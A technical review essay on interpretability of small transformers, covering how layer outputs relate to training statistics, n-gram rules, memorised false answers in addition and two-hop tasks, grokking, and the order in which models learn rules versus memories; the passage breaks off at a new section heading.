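|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 94 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 47 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 70 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 108 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 175 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 2,237 | 0.01 |

Pather set the weights by trial and error too, aiming for the closest match to the model's output. An attempt to learn them automatically did no better. Because the weights multiply raw counts, a layer's share also depends on how many strings it matches. If each string in the table occurs once in the text, layer 5 supplies about 84% of the total for "And only l", layer 4 supplies 13%, and the other four layers combined supply less than 3%.

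Over 20,000 prompts drawn at random from the text, the distance from the model's output averaged 0.17 and ranged from 0.001 to 0.999. To judge whether 0.17 is small, Pather trained the same architecture three more times from different random starting weights. The new models had about the same losses as the original, and their outputs differed from the original's by 0.11 on average.

The lookup approximates the model fairly well, but it is clearly further from the model (0.17) than a retrained model is (0.11). Pather's comparison, that 0.17 is within one standard deviation of 0.11, is too generous because the standard deviation (0.12 for the lookup) describes how much prompts differ from one another. The average over 20,000 prompts is uncertain by only about 0.001.

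A comparison with plain counting would be more informative. All 94 strings in the first example end in "y l", so counting what follows "y l" in the text could give a similar distribution. Until someone runs that baseline over the 20,000 prompts, it is hard to know how much the model's internal vectors add.

### What each layer writes

The later part of the article is about the layers' own outputs. In one experiment, Pather removed either the attention vector or the feed-forward vector from a layer's output and measured how much the model's final prediction changed.

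The other experiment tested whether a layer's feed-forward vector points towards the characters the lookup predicts for that layer. For each of the 65 characters, Pather used gradient descent to find many final states that make the model predict it with near certainty, then summarised them with a single direction. The method is close to a logit lens that uses learned directions instead of the unembedding vectors. In the last layer, for the prompt "med me Aut", the lookup predicts "o" and then "h", and the feed-forward vector aligns best with the directions for "o" (cosine 0.51) and "h" (0.41).

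For each of the 20,000 prompts, Pather counted a success when the characters that make up 90% of the lookup's probability all ranked in the top 32 of the 65 directions. The first two columns of figures give the Hellinger distances from the removals, and the last two give the success rates.

| Layer | Without attention vector | Without feed-forward vector | Alignment successes | Expected by chance |
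|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 49.7% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 52.0% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 57.3% | 18.2% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 58.2% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 68.3% | 20.6% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 81.8% | 20.8% |

The feed-forward vector matters more than the attention vector in every layer. Pather points out that this doesn't make attention dispensable, because the feed-forward network had already received the attention vector as input before the removal and could pass its information on.

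The removal results also fit poorly with the lookup's weights. Removing layer 6's feed-forward vector changes the output slightly more than removing layer 5's, yet the lookup gives layer 6 a weight of 0.01 and layer 5 a weight of 6. Removing layer 1's has a far larger effect than either, but much of that could be indirect, through the five layers that follow it, whereas no layers follow layer 6. The weights seem to reflect where similar strings are most useful for guessing the output rather than how much each layer contributes to it. This counts against the last part of the claim, that the output is a weighted sum of the layers' predictions.

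The alignment results are well above chance, but the criterion is lenient and about half of the prompts still fail it in the first two layers. Pather considers the evidence about mechanism less clear-cut than the evidence about outputs. Pather's code for the individual examples also discards the sign of the alignment, because it projects the vector onto each character's direction before comparing the two. A vector pointing directly away from "o" would score as high as one pointing towards it. If the full test used the same calculation, some of the successes may be characters that the layer was making less likely.

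These success rates use directions learned at the end of the model. When Pather used directions learned for layers 5 and 4 instead, the rates fell to 50.7% and 38.8%. This supports the logit lens, because it shows that the final coordinates work reasonably well for earlier layers of this model. However, the directions from layers 5 and 4 may also do worse because a single direction summarises those layers' states less well.

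### Did the model overfit?

Pather's model had a training loss of 0.93, equivalent to choosing among about 2.5 equally likely characters, and a held-out loss of 1.51, equivalent to about 4.5. The gap alone doesn't show that further training had begun to make the model worse on unseen text. The article gives only the final losses, so how they changed during training has to be estimated from other runs on the same file.

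*Tiny LLM Dev Log* records a similar run:

| Training step | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.44 | 1.65 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 1.49 |
| 3,000 | 1.09 | 1.48 |
| 4,000 | 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 4,500 | 0.94 | 1.51 |

The last row nearly matches Pather's model and comes 1,500 steps after the best held-out loss. sup computer's *Model Card — shakespeare-nanogpt-1 (v1)* reports a held-out loss of 1.46 and a training loss of 1.08 for a model with the same six-layer architecture. Pather's model had therefore probably overfitted, but only mildly. Its held-out loss is about 0.03 to 0.05 above what similar runs achieved, and its predictions on new text remained useful, unlike those of the GPT-2-sized model that Raschka trained on one short story.

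Its output for "And only l" doesn't look like recitation either. The string occurs in the text, but the model spreads its probability over four letters.

### Does the model compute this way?

Even a perfect match with the lookup would be weak evidence for the claimed mechanism. Training rewards a model for giving each character a probability close to how often it follows similar contexts, so any good model of this text will make predictions that resemble those frequencies, whatever mechanism it uses. Pather recognises that the lookup and the transformer could reach the same result in different ways, but suspects that they are related.

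The lookup also relies on the model for the difficult step of grouping strings. If the feed-forward vectors carry the information the model needs for its prediction, strings with similar vectors will tend to have similar continuations. Counting those continuations decodes the vector much as a probe would, and has the same limitation.

The match looks better than it would on new text because each prompt is one of the strings in the search. It always matches itself with a similarity of 1, so the count includes its true next character. At least 70% of the distinct ten-character strings occur only once in the file, so each of these has only one recorded next character, which the model may have learned during training. The effect is small when thousands of strings match and large when only a few do.

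Some of the prompts may be new to the model. The search covers the whole file, and sup computer's split of the same file holds out roughly the last tenth for validation. If Pather used a similar split, about 2,000 of the 20,000 prompts came from text the model never trained on. The article doesn't separate the two groups, although comparing them would be an easy check.

Activation patching would be a more direct test. If the first layer treats "And only l" and "l gladly l" as members of one class, swapping their feed-forward vectors in that layer should barely change the output. Swapping in a vector from an unrelated string should make the output follow that string's continuations. Removing whole vectors, as Pather did, shows that they matter but not whether the layer treats the two strings as one class.

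### Counting rules on unseen stories

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares a model with its training statistics without examining the model's internals. The main model has 12 layers and 160 million parameters. Nguyen trained it for four passes over TinyStories, a 480-million-token collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, then tested it on 100 stories outside the training data.

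The statistics come from n-grams, which are runs of $n$ tokens. A rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and, for each one, keeps it, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for instance, one rule looks up "the tired dog", another looks up "the dog", and a third looks up "the", any token, "dog". If $\alpha$ is the resulting pattern, the rule's probability for token $t$ is

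$$R_\alpha(t)=\frac{\text{number of times } \alpha \text{ is followed by } t}{\text{number of times } \alpha \text{ is followed by any token}}$$

With seven tokens there are 378 distinct rules. At each position, Nguyen picks the rule whose distribution is closest to the model's in variational distance and checks whether the rule and the model have the same top-1 prediction. The variational distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, which equals the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

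| Rules available | Same top-1 prediction as the model |
|---|---|
| One fixed rule: the longest recent run of up to 7 tokens found in the training text | 56.7% |
| Best of the recent runs of up to 7 tokens | 65.6% |
| The same, with the option of dropping tokens | 71.1% |
| The same, with wildcards as well | 78.0% |

Choosing rules by the largest single difference in probability raises the last figure to 78.9%, reported as 79% in the paper's abstract. The model predicts the true next token only 69.6% of the time, so the rules also match some of its mistakes. For example, where one story says "Roxy loved to climb", both the model and the best rule predict "play" instead of "climb".

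This result is stronger than the Shakespeare one in that the stories are new. But Nguyen chooses each rule after seeing the model's output, and with 378 candidates, some will match it by luck. Only the fixed rule in the first row could have predicted the output in advance, and it is right 21 percentage points less often than the full set. Nguyen says the rules describe the predictions without explaining them, because the method can't be used to predict which rule will fit next.

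Nguyen rules out the most trivial way to score well, which is to have one rule per vocabulary item, each giving its own token a probability of 1. Such a set would always contain a rule with the right top-1 prediction, but its rules would be far from the model's distribution whenever the model splits its probability between tokens. The distance would be at least 0.5 if two tokens were equally likely. The average distance to the best n-gram rule falls from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the larger set fits the distributions better. Even with seven tokens, over a quarter of the probability is on the wrong tokens on average.

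The results depend more on the text than on the size of the model. On Wikipedia, a 24-layer model with 1.4 billion parameters agreed with the best rule 67.7% of the time and with the fixed rule only 43.9% of the time. Nguyen compared models trained for a single pass on TinyStories. Increasing the parameters from 160 million to 1.4 billion raised accuracy on unseen stories from 63.2% to 66.9%, but agreement with the best rule barely changed, from 77.9% to 78.2%.

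Nguyen also examined where the rules fit, training the smaller model five times on differently shuffled data and sampling about 6,000 seven-token contexts from the training text. Where the five models agreed, some rule usually came close to their predictions, even for rare contexts. The converse must hold, because one rule can't be close to five conflicting predictions. The same check would be possible for the lookup with Pather's four Shakespeare models, by comparing the lookup's errors on prompts where the models agree and on prompts where they don't.

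Both studies find that training statistics describe much of what a small model predicts, and both rely on the model to select the relevant statistics. Pather uses the model's internal vectors to select them, and Nguyen uses its output. How the model makes that selection is still unexplained.

### Detecting overfitting without held-out text

During training, the 160-million-parameter model's predictions first moved closer to all the rules. Later they moved away from rules that use at most four tokens of context but kept moving closer to those that use six or seven. Nguyen used this shift towards longer contexts to create an overfitting test that needs only the training text.

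To produce overfitting, Nguyen trained the 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten passes. The appendix of the paper dates its first signs to around the fourth pass. At each stage Nguyen also measured the loss with the model's context cut to the last $n$ tokens, for $n$ from 1 to 7:

$$p_n(t\mid C)=p(t\mid C_{-n}\cdots C_{-1})$$

With the full context, the training and held-out losses separate in the usual way. With two to seven tokens of context, they stay close, and both eventually rise. Nguyen therefore proposes measuring the loss on short pieces of training text and stopping training when that loss begins to rise.

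The method works because a short context contains too little information to identify a memorised passage. A phrase of three common words appears in thousands of stories, so the model can't use it to recall a particular one and can only predict what usually follows. The model therefore handles short pieces of training text much like unseen text. In Nguyen's interpretation, the overfitting model devotes capacity to memorising long contexts and loses some of what it had learned about short ones.

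The evidence comes from one model trained on one dataset, and a false alarm seems possible. During training, a model rarely has to predict from only three or four tokens, so it could get worse at this by specialising in long contexts, even as its ordinary held-out loss improved. Training on fresh text with no repetition would help settle this. If the short-context loss rose there too, the test would be detecting something other than overfitting.

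Whether a prompt counts as short also depends on the text. Pather's prompts are only ten characters long, out of a possible 256, but most ten-character strings in the Shakespeare file occur only once, so ten characters are usually enough to identify the passage. A version of Nguyen's test for that model would need prompts of perhaps three or four characters.

### Contributions that match no training statistic

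If each part of a model predicted what usually follows in training, none of them should strongly favour a token that never follows. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such a case in a model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so its logits split exactly into three parts:

$$\text{logits}=x\,W_U+a\,W_U+m\,W_U$$

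Here $x$ is the embedding of the current token and its position (the direct path), $a$ is what attention adds, and $m$ is what the feed-forward network adds. This is direct logit attribution again, applied to the parts of a single layer.

One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in capitals in the titles of some scientific papers. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although no path ranks "E" first. The top prediction is " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the feed-forward network. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from all three.

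This is possible because the model adds logits, and adding logits multiplies probabilities. Suppose one component alone would give *cat*, *dog* and *the* probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another would give them 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60. Averaging these probabilities gives *dog* 0.39, but adding the logits gives it 0.93. The Shakespeare lookup adds counts, which is a form of averaging, so it can't reproduce this effect. It can only make a confident prediction if the layers with the most weight already do.

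In the direct path, the token "IN" by itself gives its largest score to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Turner, Wu and Batson attribute such scores to compression. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but only 256 numbers per state, so it can't set the score for every pair of tokens independently, and improving some pairs disturbs others. They use the term "interference weights" for the resulting connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the predictions. Overfitting can't be the reason for the "utions" score, because the model was trained on about 98 million tokens exactly once and its losses on training and test text are nearly equal (3.33 and 3.38).

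The scores alone don't show which ones are useful to the model. To find out, Turner, Wu and Batson expanded the model into about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, attention, feed-forward features and logits, then applied two measures. *Effectiveness* estimates how much a connection changes the output distribution. *Helpfulness* is the average increase in loss when they remove the connection.

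The link from "IN" to "utions" is harmful but has almost no effect. It is about a thousand times less effective than the strongest links from "IN", because the other paths make "utions" so unlikely that the extra score barely matters. Ranked by effectiveness instead of raw size, the top links from "IN" lead to plausible capitals, with "T" first and "E" second.

Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but the middle range mixed helpful and harmful ones that effectiveness could not separate. Measuring helpfulness does separate them, but it takes a lot of computation even in a model this small. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 48% were helpful on average, which leaves too many to read one by one.

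The top-ranked token of a single component can be noise that the rest of the model cancels. An ordinary logit lens decodes the running sum of components, which includes some of this cancellation, but an early-layer prediction can still contain noise that later components would cancel.

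## Small models that memorise wrong answers

The Shakespeare model's prediction of "o" after "med me Aut" doesn't show whether the model has memorised that passage or learned how such words usually continue. False sums such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct answer is 5485) remove this ambiguity because the memorised answer differs from the correct one. Du and colleagues used such sums to track both answers, first through training and then through the layers.

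### Learning 2,000 false sums

The addition model has four layers, 256 numbers per hidden state and four attention heads per layer. A standard transformer of these dimensions has about 3 million parameters. The model reads a sum character by character and, after the "=", produces the answer one digit at a time. The two numbers in each sum are between 1000 and 4999. Of the 40,000 training sums, 2,000 have a random false answer that differs from the true one in all four digits. Another 10,000 sums, all with true answers, are held out. Training took 12,000 steps, or about 600 passes through the training sums.

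By the end of training, the model was almost perfect on the true training sums, the held-out sums and the false answers. But it learned the true answers first, even for the falsely labelled sums. By step 4,000 it gave the true answer to about 100% of them, although those answers never appeared in training. At that point it would answer 3012 + 2473 with 5485. One sentence of the paper swaps the true and false answers, but its definitions make clear which is which. Accuracy on the true answers fell and accuracy on the false ones rose only after step 5,000, when the model had seen each false answer about 250 times.

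The model may have learned the rule much earlier. For a later analysis, Du and colleagues use the checkpoint from step 1,000 as their model "before memorisation", and report that it too gave the true answer on about 100% of these sums.

A likely reason for this order is that learning to add lowers the loss on 38,000 sums at once, whereas memorising 7143 as the answer to 3012 + 2473 lowers it on only one. Once the model adds well, it confidently predicts 5485 for that sum, so its loss on the false answer 7143 is very high. Nearly all the remaining training loss then comes from the 2,000 false answers, and they dominate the gradient.

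Before memorisation began, the model was about as accurate on the falsely labelled sums as on held-out sums, so the false labels had little visible effect on its answers. Held-out accuracy stayed near 100% even after the model memorised the false answers, so this form of overfitting was almost harmless here.

### The layers of the fitted addition model

The finished model might produce a false answer by recognising the sum and skipping the addition, or by adding as usual and then replacing the result. Du and colleagues investigated this by applying the logit lens at the "=" position, where the model predicts the first digit of the answer. They number the layers from 0, so layer 2 is the third of four and layer 3 is the last.

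| State, on falsely labelled sums | Top-1 is the true first digit | Top-1 is the false first digit |
|---|---|---|
| After the third layer (layer 2 in the paper) | about 50% | about 10% |
| After the last layer (layer 3 in the paper) | about 0% | about 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the model still computes the correct sum but overrides it near the final layer. They found the same two stages in a much larger model with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture (about half a billion parameters), trained from random weights on this task alone.

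The test covers only the first digit because that digit largely determines the rest. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit after a memorised sum, the model completed the true answer almost perfectly. Given "3012+2473=5", it would continue with 485. This is good evidence, independent of any readout, that the model can still add these particular sums after memorising wrong answers to them.

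The 50% figure needs a closer look because the first digit of a sum is easy to guess. The digit is always between 2 and 9, and the middle values are the most common, so always guessing 5 would be right about 22% of the time.

Adding just the two leading digits does much better. For 3012 + 2473, this correctly gives 3 + 2 = 5. It also gives 5 for 3612 + 2473, but the true sum is 6085 because the remaining digits add up to more than 999 and carry a 1. With numbers drawn evenly from this range, such a carry occurs in almost exactly half of all sums. This method would therefore score 50%, the same as the logit lens after the third layer.

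Du and colleagues note in an appendix that a linear probe could reach 50% through this shortcut, by learning which first digit goes with each pair of leading digits. They therefore used the logit lens, which needs no training. This prevents the readout from taking the shortcut, but the model itself may have added only the leading digits by that layer. If the model had also used the hundreds digits in a form the lens could decode, the score could have been about 95%.

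Splitting the sums by whether they involve a carry would settle this. If the lens is nearly always right without a carry and nearly always wrong with one, the third layer has computed only part of the sum. If the lens is right about half the time in both groups, there must be another cause, such as the lens decoding the state incorrectly.

The 10% for the false digit is close to chance. When the lens shows a wrong digit, that digit will match the false label by luck about one time in seven, or in roughly 7% of all cases. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper makes, which is that the model does at least part of the addition on sums whose answers it has memorised, and that the false answer becomes readable only in the last layer.

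### Two-hop questions

The second task uses invented people and relationships. The model learns from separate sentences that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen, and must then answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Drew is the bridge entity, the intermediate result that links the two facts. The dataset has three groups of 20 people, with 20 relations for each hop, which gives 800 facts and 8,000 possible questions. The model trained on every fact, each in five wordings, and on 6,400 of the questions, 320 of which had a false answer.

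On this task, with 10% false labels, a four-layer model answered only 68% of the held-out questions correctly, so Du and colleagues used eight layers. The order of learning was the same as for addition, except that accuracy on the true answers to falsely labelled questions never reached 100%.

Du and colleagues used linear probes instead of the logit lens to examine this model's layers. After the sixth layer, a probe recovered the true answer to over 30% of the falsely labelled questions, compared with the 5% expected from guessing among 20 people. The memorised answers became readable at the fifth layer, and the answers to held-out questions at the third.

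Each probe was trained on four-fifths of the falsely labelled questions and tested on the remaining 64. An accuracy of 30% means about 19 correct answers, whereas guessing would give about three, so the result is not luck. But a probe can learn part of a task itself, and it could do so here because the questions share facts. Each second-hop fact, such as Drew's crush on Helen, underlies 20 questions, and I estimate that about 45% of the test questions share their second hop with a question in the probe's training set. If a hidden state stores "Drew" and "crush" separately, the probe could learn from one question that the pair goes with "Helen" and apply this to another. Testing the probe only on second-hop facts absent from its training set would rule this out.

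The false answers don't have this problem because they are random. A probe can't infer one from the others, so if it predicts them correctly on test questions, the model's activations must encode them.

### Removing the bridge entity

The model could memorise a false answer by going straight from the words of the question to the stored name, without identifying Adam's mentor (the bridge entity). To test this, Du and colleagues deleted the bridge entity from the hidden states.

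The researchers trained a linear probe to identify the bridge entity at one layer, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this until a new probe scored below 10%. They put the altered state back into the model and measured the average probability of the expected answer. Removing the bridge entity substantially lowered the probability of the memorised answers, most of all after the third layer. The probability fell even further for held-out questions, which actually require the bridge entity.

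This is better evidence than a readout, but the controls are weak. The controls removed only a single random direction or the average of the bridge-entity vectors. A probe that distinguishes 20 people uses up to 20 directions, and the procedure took up to three rounds, so it may have removed as many as 60 of the 256 dimensions. Some of the damage could come from removing that much of the state. A fairer control would remove the same number of random directions.

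Du and colleagues found further evidence for this by treating the model as a network of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers, and searching for the smallest set of connections that preserves its answers. The set for memorised answers overlapped heavily with the set for held-out answers, and often contained all of it. For addition, the memorised answers needed a very large number of connections.

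### Where the false answers are stored

A model could store a false answer like an entry in a table, found only when every part of the question matches. Alternatively, each part of the input could contribute some evidence for the answer, so that losing one part would weaken the memory without erasing it. To compare these possibilities, Du and colleagues disabled attention heads and measured

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}}-\ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

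Here $\ell$ is the average logit of the expected answer, measured separately in the altered run, in a run corrupted with material from another input, and in a normal run. If these logits are 8, 2 and 10 respectively, the faithfulness is $(8 - 2)/(10 - 2) = 0.75$, so the alteration has removed a quarter of the effect.

In the two-hop model, the important heads attend to the parts of the question in order. One head in the first layer attends to the person (Adam), two in the second layer to the first relation (mentor), and one in the third to the second relation (crush). Disabling any of these steps caused a large drop for held-out questions and a smaller one for memorised answers.

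In the addition model, all four important heads are in the first layer. Two attend to the leading digits and two to the hundreds digits. Disabling the leading-digit heads badly damaged addition and did less damage to memorised answers. Disabling the hundreds heads damaged memorised answers about as much as disabling the leading-digit heads did, but hardly affected addition. This makes sense for the first digit of a sum, because the hundreds digits affect it only through the carry.

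Du and colleagues take the milder, more even losses as evidence that the memories are distributed. The training data also supports this, since about 25 sums share the same first two digits in both numbers, and on average only one of them has a false label. To answer 3012 + 2473 with 7143 and still get the others right, the model must also use the tens and units. But the faithfulness figures are averages, so they are less decisive than they look. A drop of a quarter could mean that every memory became weaker, or that a quarter of the memories disappeared and the rest were unaffected.

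The most specific evidence comes from individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward networks. Du and colleagues compared the finished addition model with its checkpoint from step 1,000. In the checkpoint, one neuron is active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. It mostly keeps this pattern in the finished model, but for 3536 + 4028, which the training data falsely gives as 6108, its activation falls from 2.07 to 0.18. The true sum, 7564, is within the neuron's usual range, so the drop weakens support for the true answer. Du and colleagues call this mechanism "outlier heuristics".

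A test on whole layers replaced the finished model's feed-forward activations with those from the earlier checkpoint. In the higher layers, this sharply reduced the faithfulness of the memorised answers but only slightly reduced that of held-out sums, and held-out accuracy returned to 100%. In the lower layers, even activations from an unrelated sum did little harm. The false answers therefore depend on changes in the higher layers' activations, which fits the logit lens result. This doesn't fully locate the memories, because changes to weights lower in the model could have partly caused those changes in activations.

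Memorisation also depends on model size. A four-layer addition model with 256 numbers per state memorised every false sum, but an eight-layer model with 128 did not. Du and colleagues limited false labels to 10%, and expect generalisation to eventually collapse at higher rates.

### Memorising first: grokking

Du and colleagues acknowledge that models don't always learn the rule first, and cite grokking as the best-known counterexample. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small sets of algorithmically generated examples. Some networks fitted the training examples while still at chance accuracy on unseen ones, then reached perfect accuracy on the unseen examples long afterwards. This took more training when the training set was smaller.

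*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small transformer goes from memorising its training examples to answering new ones correctly. The model has one layer, with 128 numbers per state and 512 feed-forward neurons. It learns addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, all with correct answers. The model soon reached 100% accuracy on these pairs, but its accuracy on the others approached 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training set.

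The finished model adds by rotation. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, combines the two angles and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer $c$. It does this at five speeds of rotation, or frequencies, and its logits are approximately

$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and learned weights $\alpha_k$. This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. For the right answer every cosine is 1.

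One frequency isn't enough to reliably distinguish the right answer from wrong ones. For 100 + 20 at $k$ = 14, the wrong answer 15 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. Adding the cosines for all five frequencies with equal weights separates them, giving 5 for the right answer and 1.40 for 15.

Interventions confirm that the model relies on these frequencies. Removing any one of them from the logits significantly raised the loss, while removing everything except these frequencies lowered it by 70%.

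### Two losses that show the rule forming

Knowing the finished rule allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it in earlier checkpoints. A Fourier transform splits the logits into waves of different frequencies, and two measures are based on this split:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the waves that the rule uses, along with a constant, and measures how well the model would do with these alone.
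- **Excluded loss** removes the five frequencies, keeps everything else and measures the loss on the training pairs. If the model answers from memory, the removal should make little difference. If it uses the rule, the loss should rise.

| Passes through the data | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400: memorisation | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
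| 1,400–9,400: rule forms | stays low | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000: clean-up | stays low | falls suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the middle row's roughly 8,000 passes, the model gradually shifted from memorised answers to the rule, but accuracy did not show this and neither the training loss nor the held-out loss changed much. The restricted loss fell while the ordinary held-out loss did not, so the components that the restricted loss leaves out must have been spoiling the predictions on unseen pairs. The model improved suddenly when training removed those components, after the rule had largely formed.

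Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal of the memorised answers to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The rule needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so once the rule works, weight decay favours keeping it and dropping them. In their experiments, models without weight decay or a similar penalty did not grok.

The logit lens would be a poor substitute for these measures here. The model's only intermediate state at the "=" position lies between attention and the feed-forward network, and Nanda and colleagues found that the model was just as accurate when they stopped this state from passing directly to the output. The lens would therefore measure a direct contribution to the logits that is unnecessary for the answer. The two losses separate the rule from memorisation within the final output rather than by comparing layers.

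The progress measures work only for this task, and only because Nanda and colleagues already understood the finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this as typical of progress measures, which researchers usually derive at the end of training and then apply to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the sudden improvement will happen.

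Two-hop tasks suit the logit lens better, since their intermediate result, the bridge entity, is a word. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) applied the lens to checkpoints of a transformer as it grokked such a task. At the position of the first relation, the bridge entity was strongly present in the middle layers from when the model had just fitted its training set until the end of grokking. The first hop was therefore readable before the model could reliably combine facts in new ways.

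*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) tracked transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer during training. It tested them on new combinations involving facts that had never appeared in a two-hop training question. Whenever a model answered correctly in the first 300,000 steps, the bridge entity was readable with the lens in the intermediate layers.

### False answers in modular addition

Nanda and colleagues used only correct answers, so a memorised answer and a computed one look the same in their model's output. Two other studies added false labels to modular addition data, mostly using networks with two layers of weights and no attention.

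In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) gave random labels to 35% of the training examples for addition modulo 97. Without weight decay or any other explicit penalty on its weights, the network ended with nearly 100% accuracy on both the unseen examples and the corrupted training set, as in Du and colleagues' experiment but with seven times the share of false labels. Nanda and colleagues' finding that grokking needs such a penalty therefore doesn't hold for every network.

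With strong weight decay, the network first learned every training label, then unlearned the false ones. Its training accuracy dropped from 100% to about 65%, the share of uncorrupted examples, while accuracy on unseen examples stayed near 100%. It gave the true answers to the corrupted training examples. Late training had replaced true answers with false ones in Du and colleagues' model, but it did the reverse here, probably because the weight-decay penalty outweighed the benefit of fitting the false labels. Doshi and colleagues found that weight decay also favours the rule over memorisation in one-layer transformers.

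This network used different neurons for the rule and the memories. Neurons with regular, wave-like weights carried the rule. Removing the other neurons lowered accuracy on the false labels but left accuracy on unseen examples high. In Du and colleagues' transformers, by contrast, the rule and the memories overlapped.

The benefit of removing neurons that seem to store memories may be peculiar to the network's simple design, in which each neuron squares its input. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) used the more common ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Removing the neurons that seemed to store memories helped much less in this network. Keeping every neuron but filtering each one to its strongest frequency worked far better. Even when 80% of the labels were false, the filtered network was almost perfect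 on unseen examples, although the unfiltered output was often wrong.

A probe can supply a rule that the network has not learned. The filter imposes the wave shape, but the network can add only if the waves in a neuron's input and output weights are also correctly aligned, and the filter takes this alignment from the trained weights. Liu and Lu found that the alignment closely matched the known solution for squaring neurons. The network had therefore learned the rule, but its memorised answers masked it.

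Liu and Lu also found a third order of learning, in which accuracy on the false labels rose slightly before accuracy on the true ones early in training. They link this to computing each step from the entire training set, which can give each false example a larger gradient than a true one. The same order appeared with handwritten digits. Du and colleagues used batches of 2,048 sums out of 40,000, which might explain why their model learned the false labels last, but the task also differs. In ordinary addition, the leading digits give an approximate answer, so a partly learned rule already helps, while modular addition has no similar approximation. Training Du and colleagues' model on full batches would separate the two explanations.

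### Data diversity and the order of learning

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives the clearest account of what determines the order. In-context learning means adapting to a pattern in the prompt without changing the weights. The model is a two-layer transformer with 64 numbers per state, trained on sequences from a fixed set of $K$ Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next item depends only on the current one, so a table of probabilities describes it completely. Each chain has ten possible items.

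The model can predict such a sequence in two ways. It can count which items have followed the current one so far, which works for any chain. It can also identify which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence and use that chain's stored table. The second method needs less of the sequence to predict well but fails on a new chain. Memorisation here means storing these tables, not individual sequences.

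| Number of training chains | What happens after a brief early stage |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The model memorises the chains and never learns the general method |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learns the general method first and memorises later |
| More than about 7,000 | It learns the general method and keeps it |

In the early stage, the model just predicts the items that have appeared most often in the sequence, at every level of diversity. This already works on new chains, though poorly.

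The lower threshold arises from competition between learning the general method and memorising the chains. The time needed to learn the general method hardly depends on the number of chains, $K$, whereas memorising takes longer as $K$ grows. Whichever method predicts better first gets more weight in the output, and so more of the gradient, while the model learns the other more slowly. Among runs with 94 chains that differed only in their random starting weights, some learned the general method early and others had not learned it after 50,000 steps.

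Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speed of each process. Slowing the general method's circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the model which chain it was reading sped up memorisation and raised the threshold tenfold. Both changes moved the threshold in the predicted direction, which suggests that the race explains the curves and doesn't just describe them.

The upper threshold seems to be a limit on capacity. Below it, storing the chains eventually gives a lower training loss than the general method, so with enough training the model overfits. Overfitting takes longer as $K$ approaches the threshold. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from these growing delays, and a separate estimate based on the share of chains memorised gives about 5,000.

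The middle row of the table resembles Du and colleagues' experiment, in which the model learned a general rule from 38,000 varied true sums before it memorised the exceptions. Nanda and colleagues' model, trained on 3,830 pairs, memorised early instead. When they provided enough data, the delay between fitting the training pairs and generalising disappeared. The comparison is loose because the thresholds depend on the task and the model. The race also doesn't explain the last stage of grokking. In Gibson and colleagues' account, a model that starts by memorising a small set of chains continues to rely on memorisation, whereas Nanda and colleagues' model later stopped relying on it under weight decay.

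Something similar may happen with ordinary text. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, trained an 11.5-million-parameter model on simple stories and repeatedly tested it on particular skills. Three of eight structural skills peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then declined in all five runs. For example, accuracy fell from 74% to 24% on ending sentences and from 89% to 64% on adjective order. Li and Sreedhar hypothesise that this reflects a gap between memorising and generalising. Without false labels or a known rule, it is hard to show that memorisation replaced these skills.

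### Reading every layer while a tiny text is overfitted

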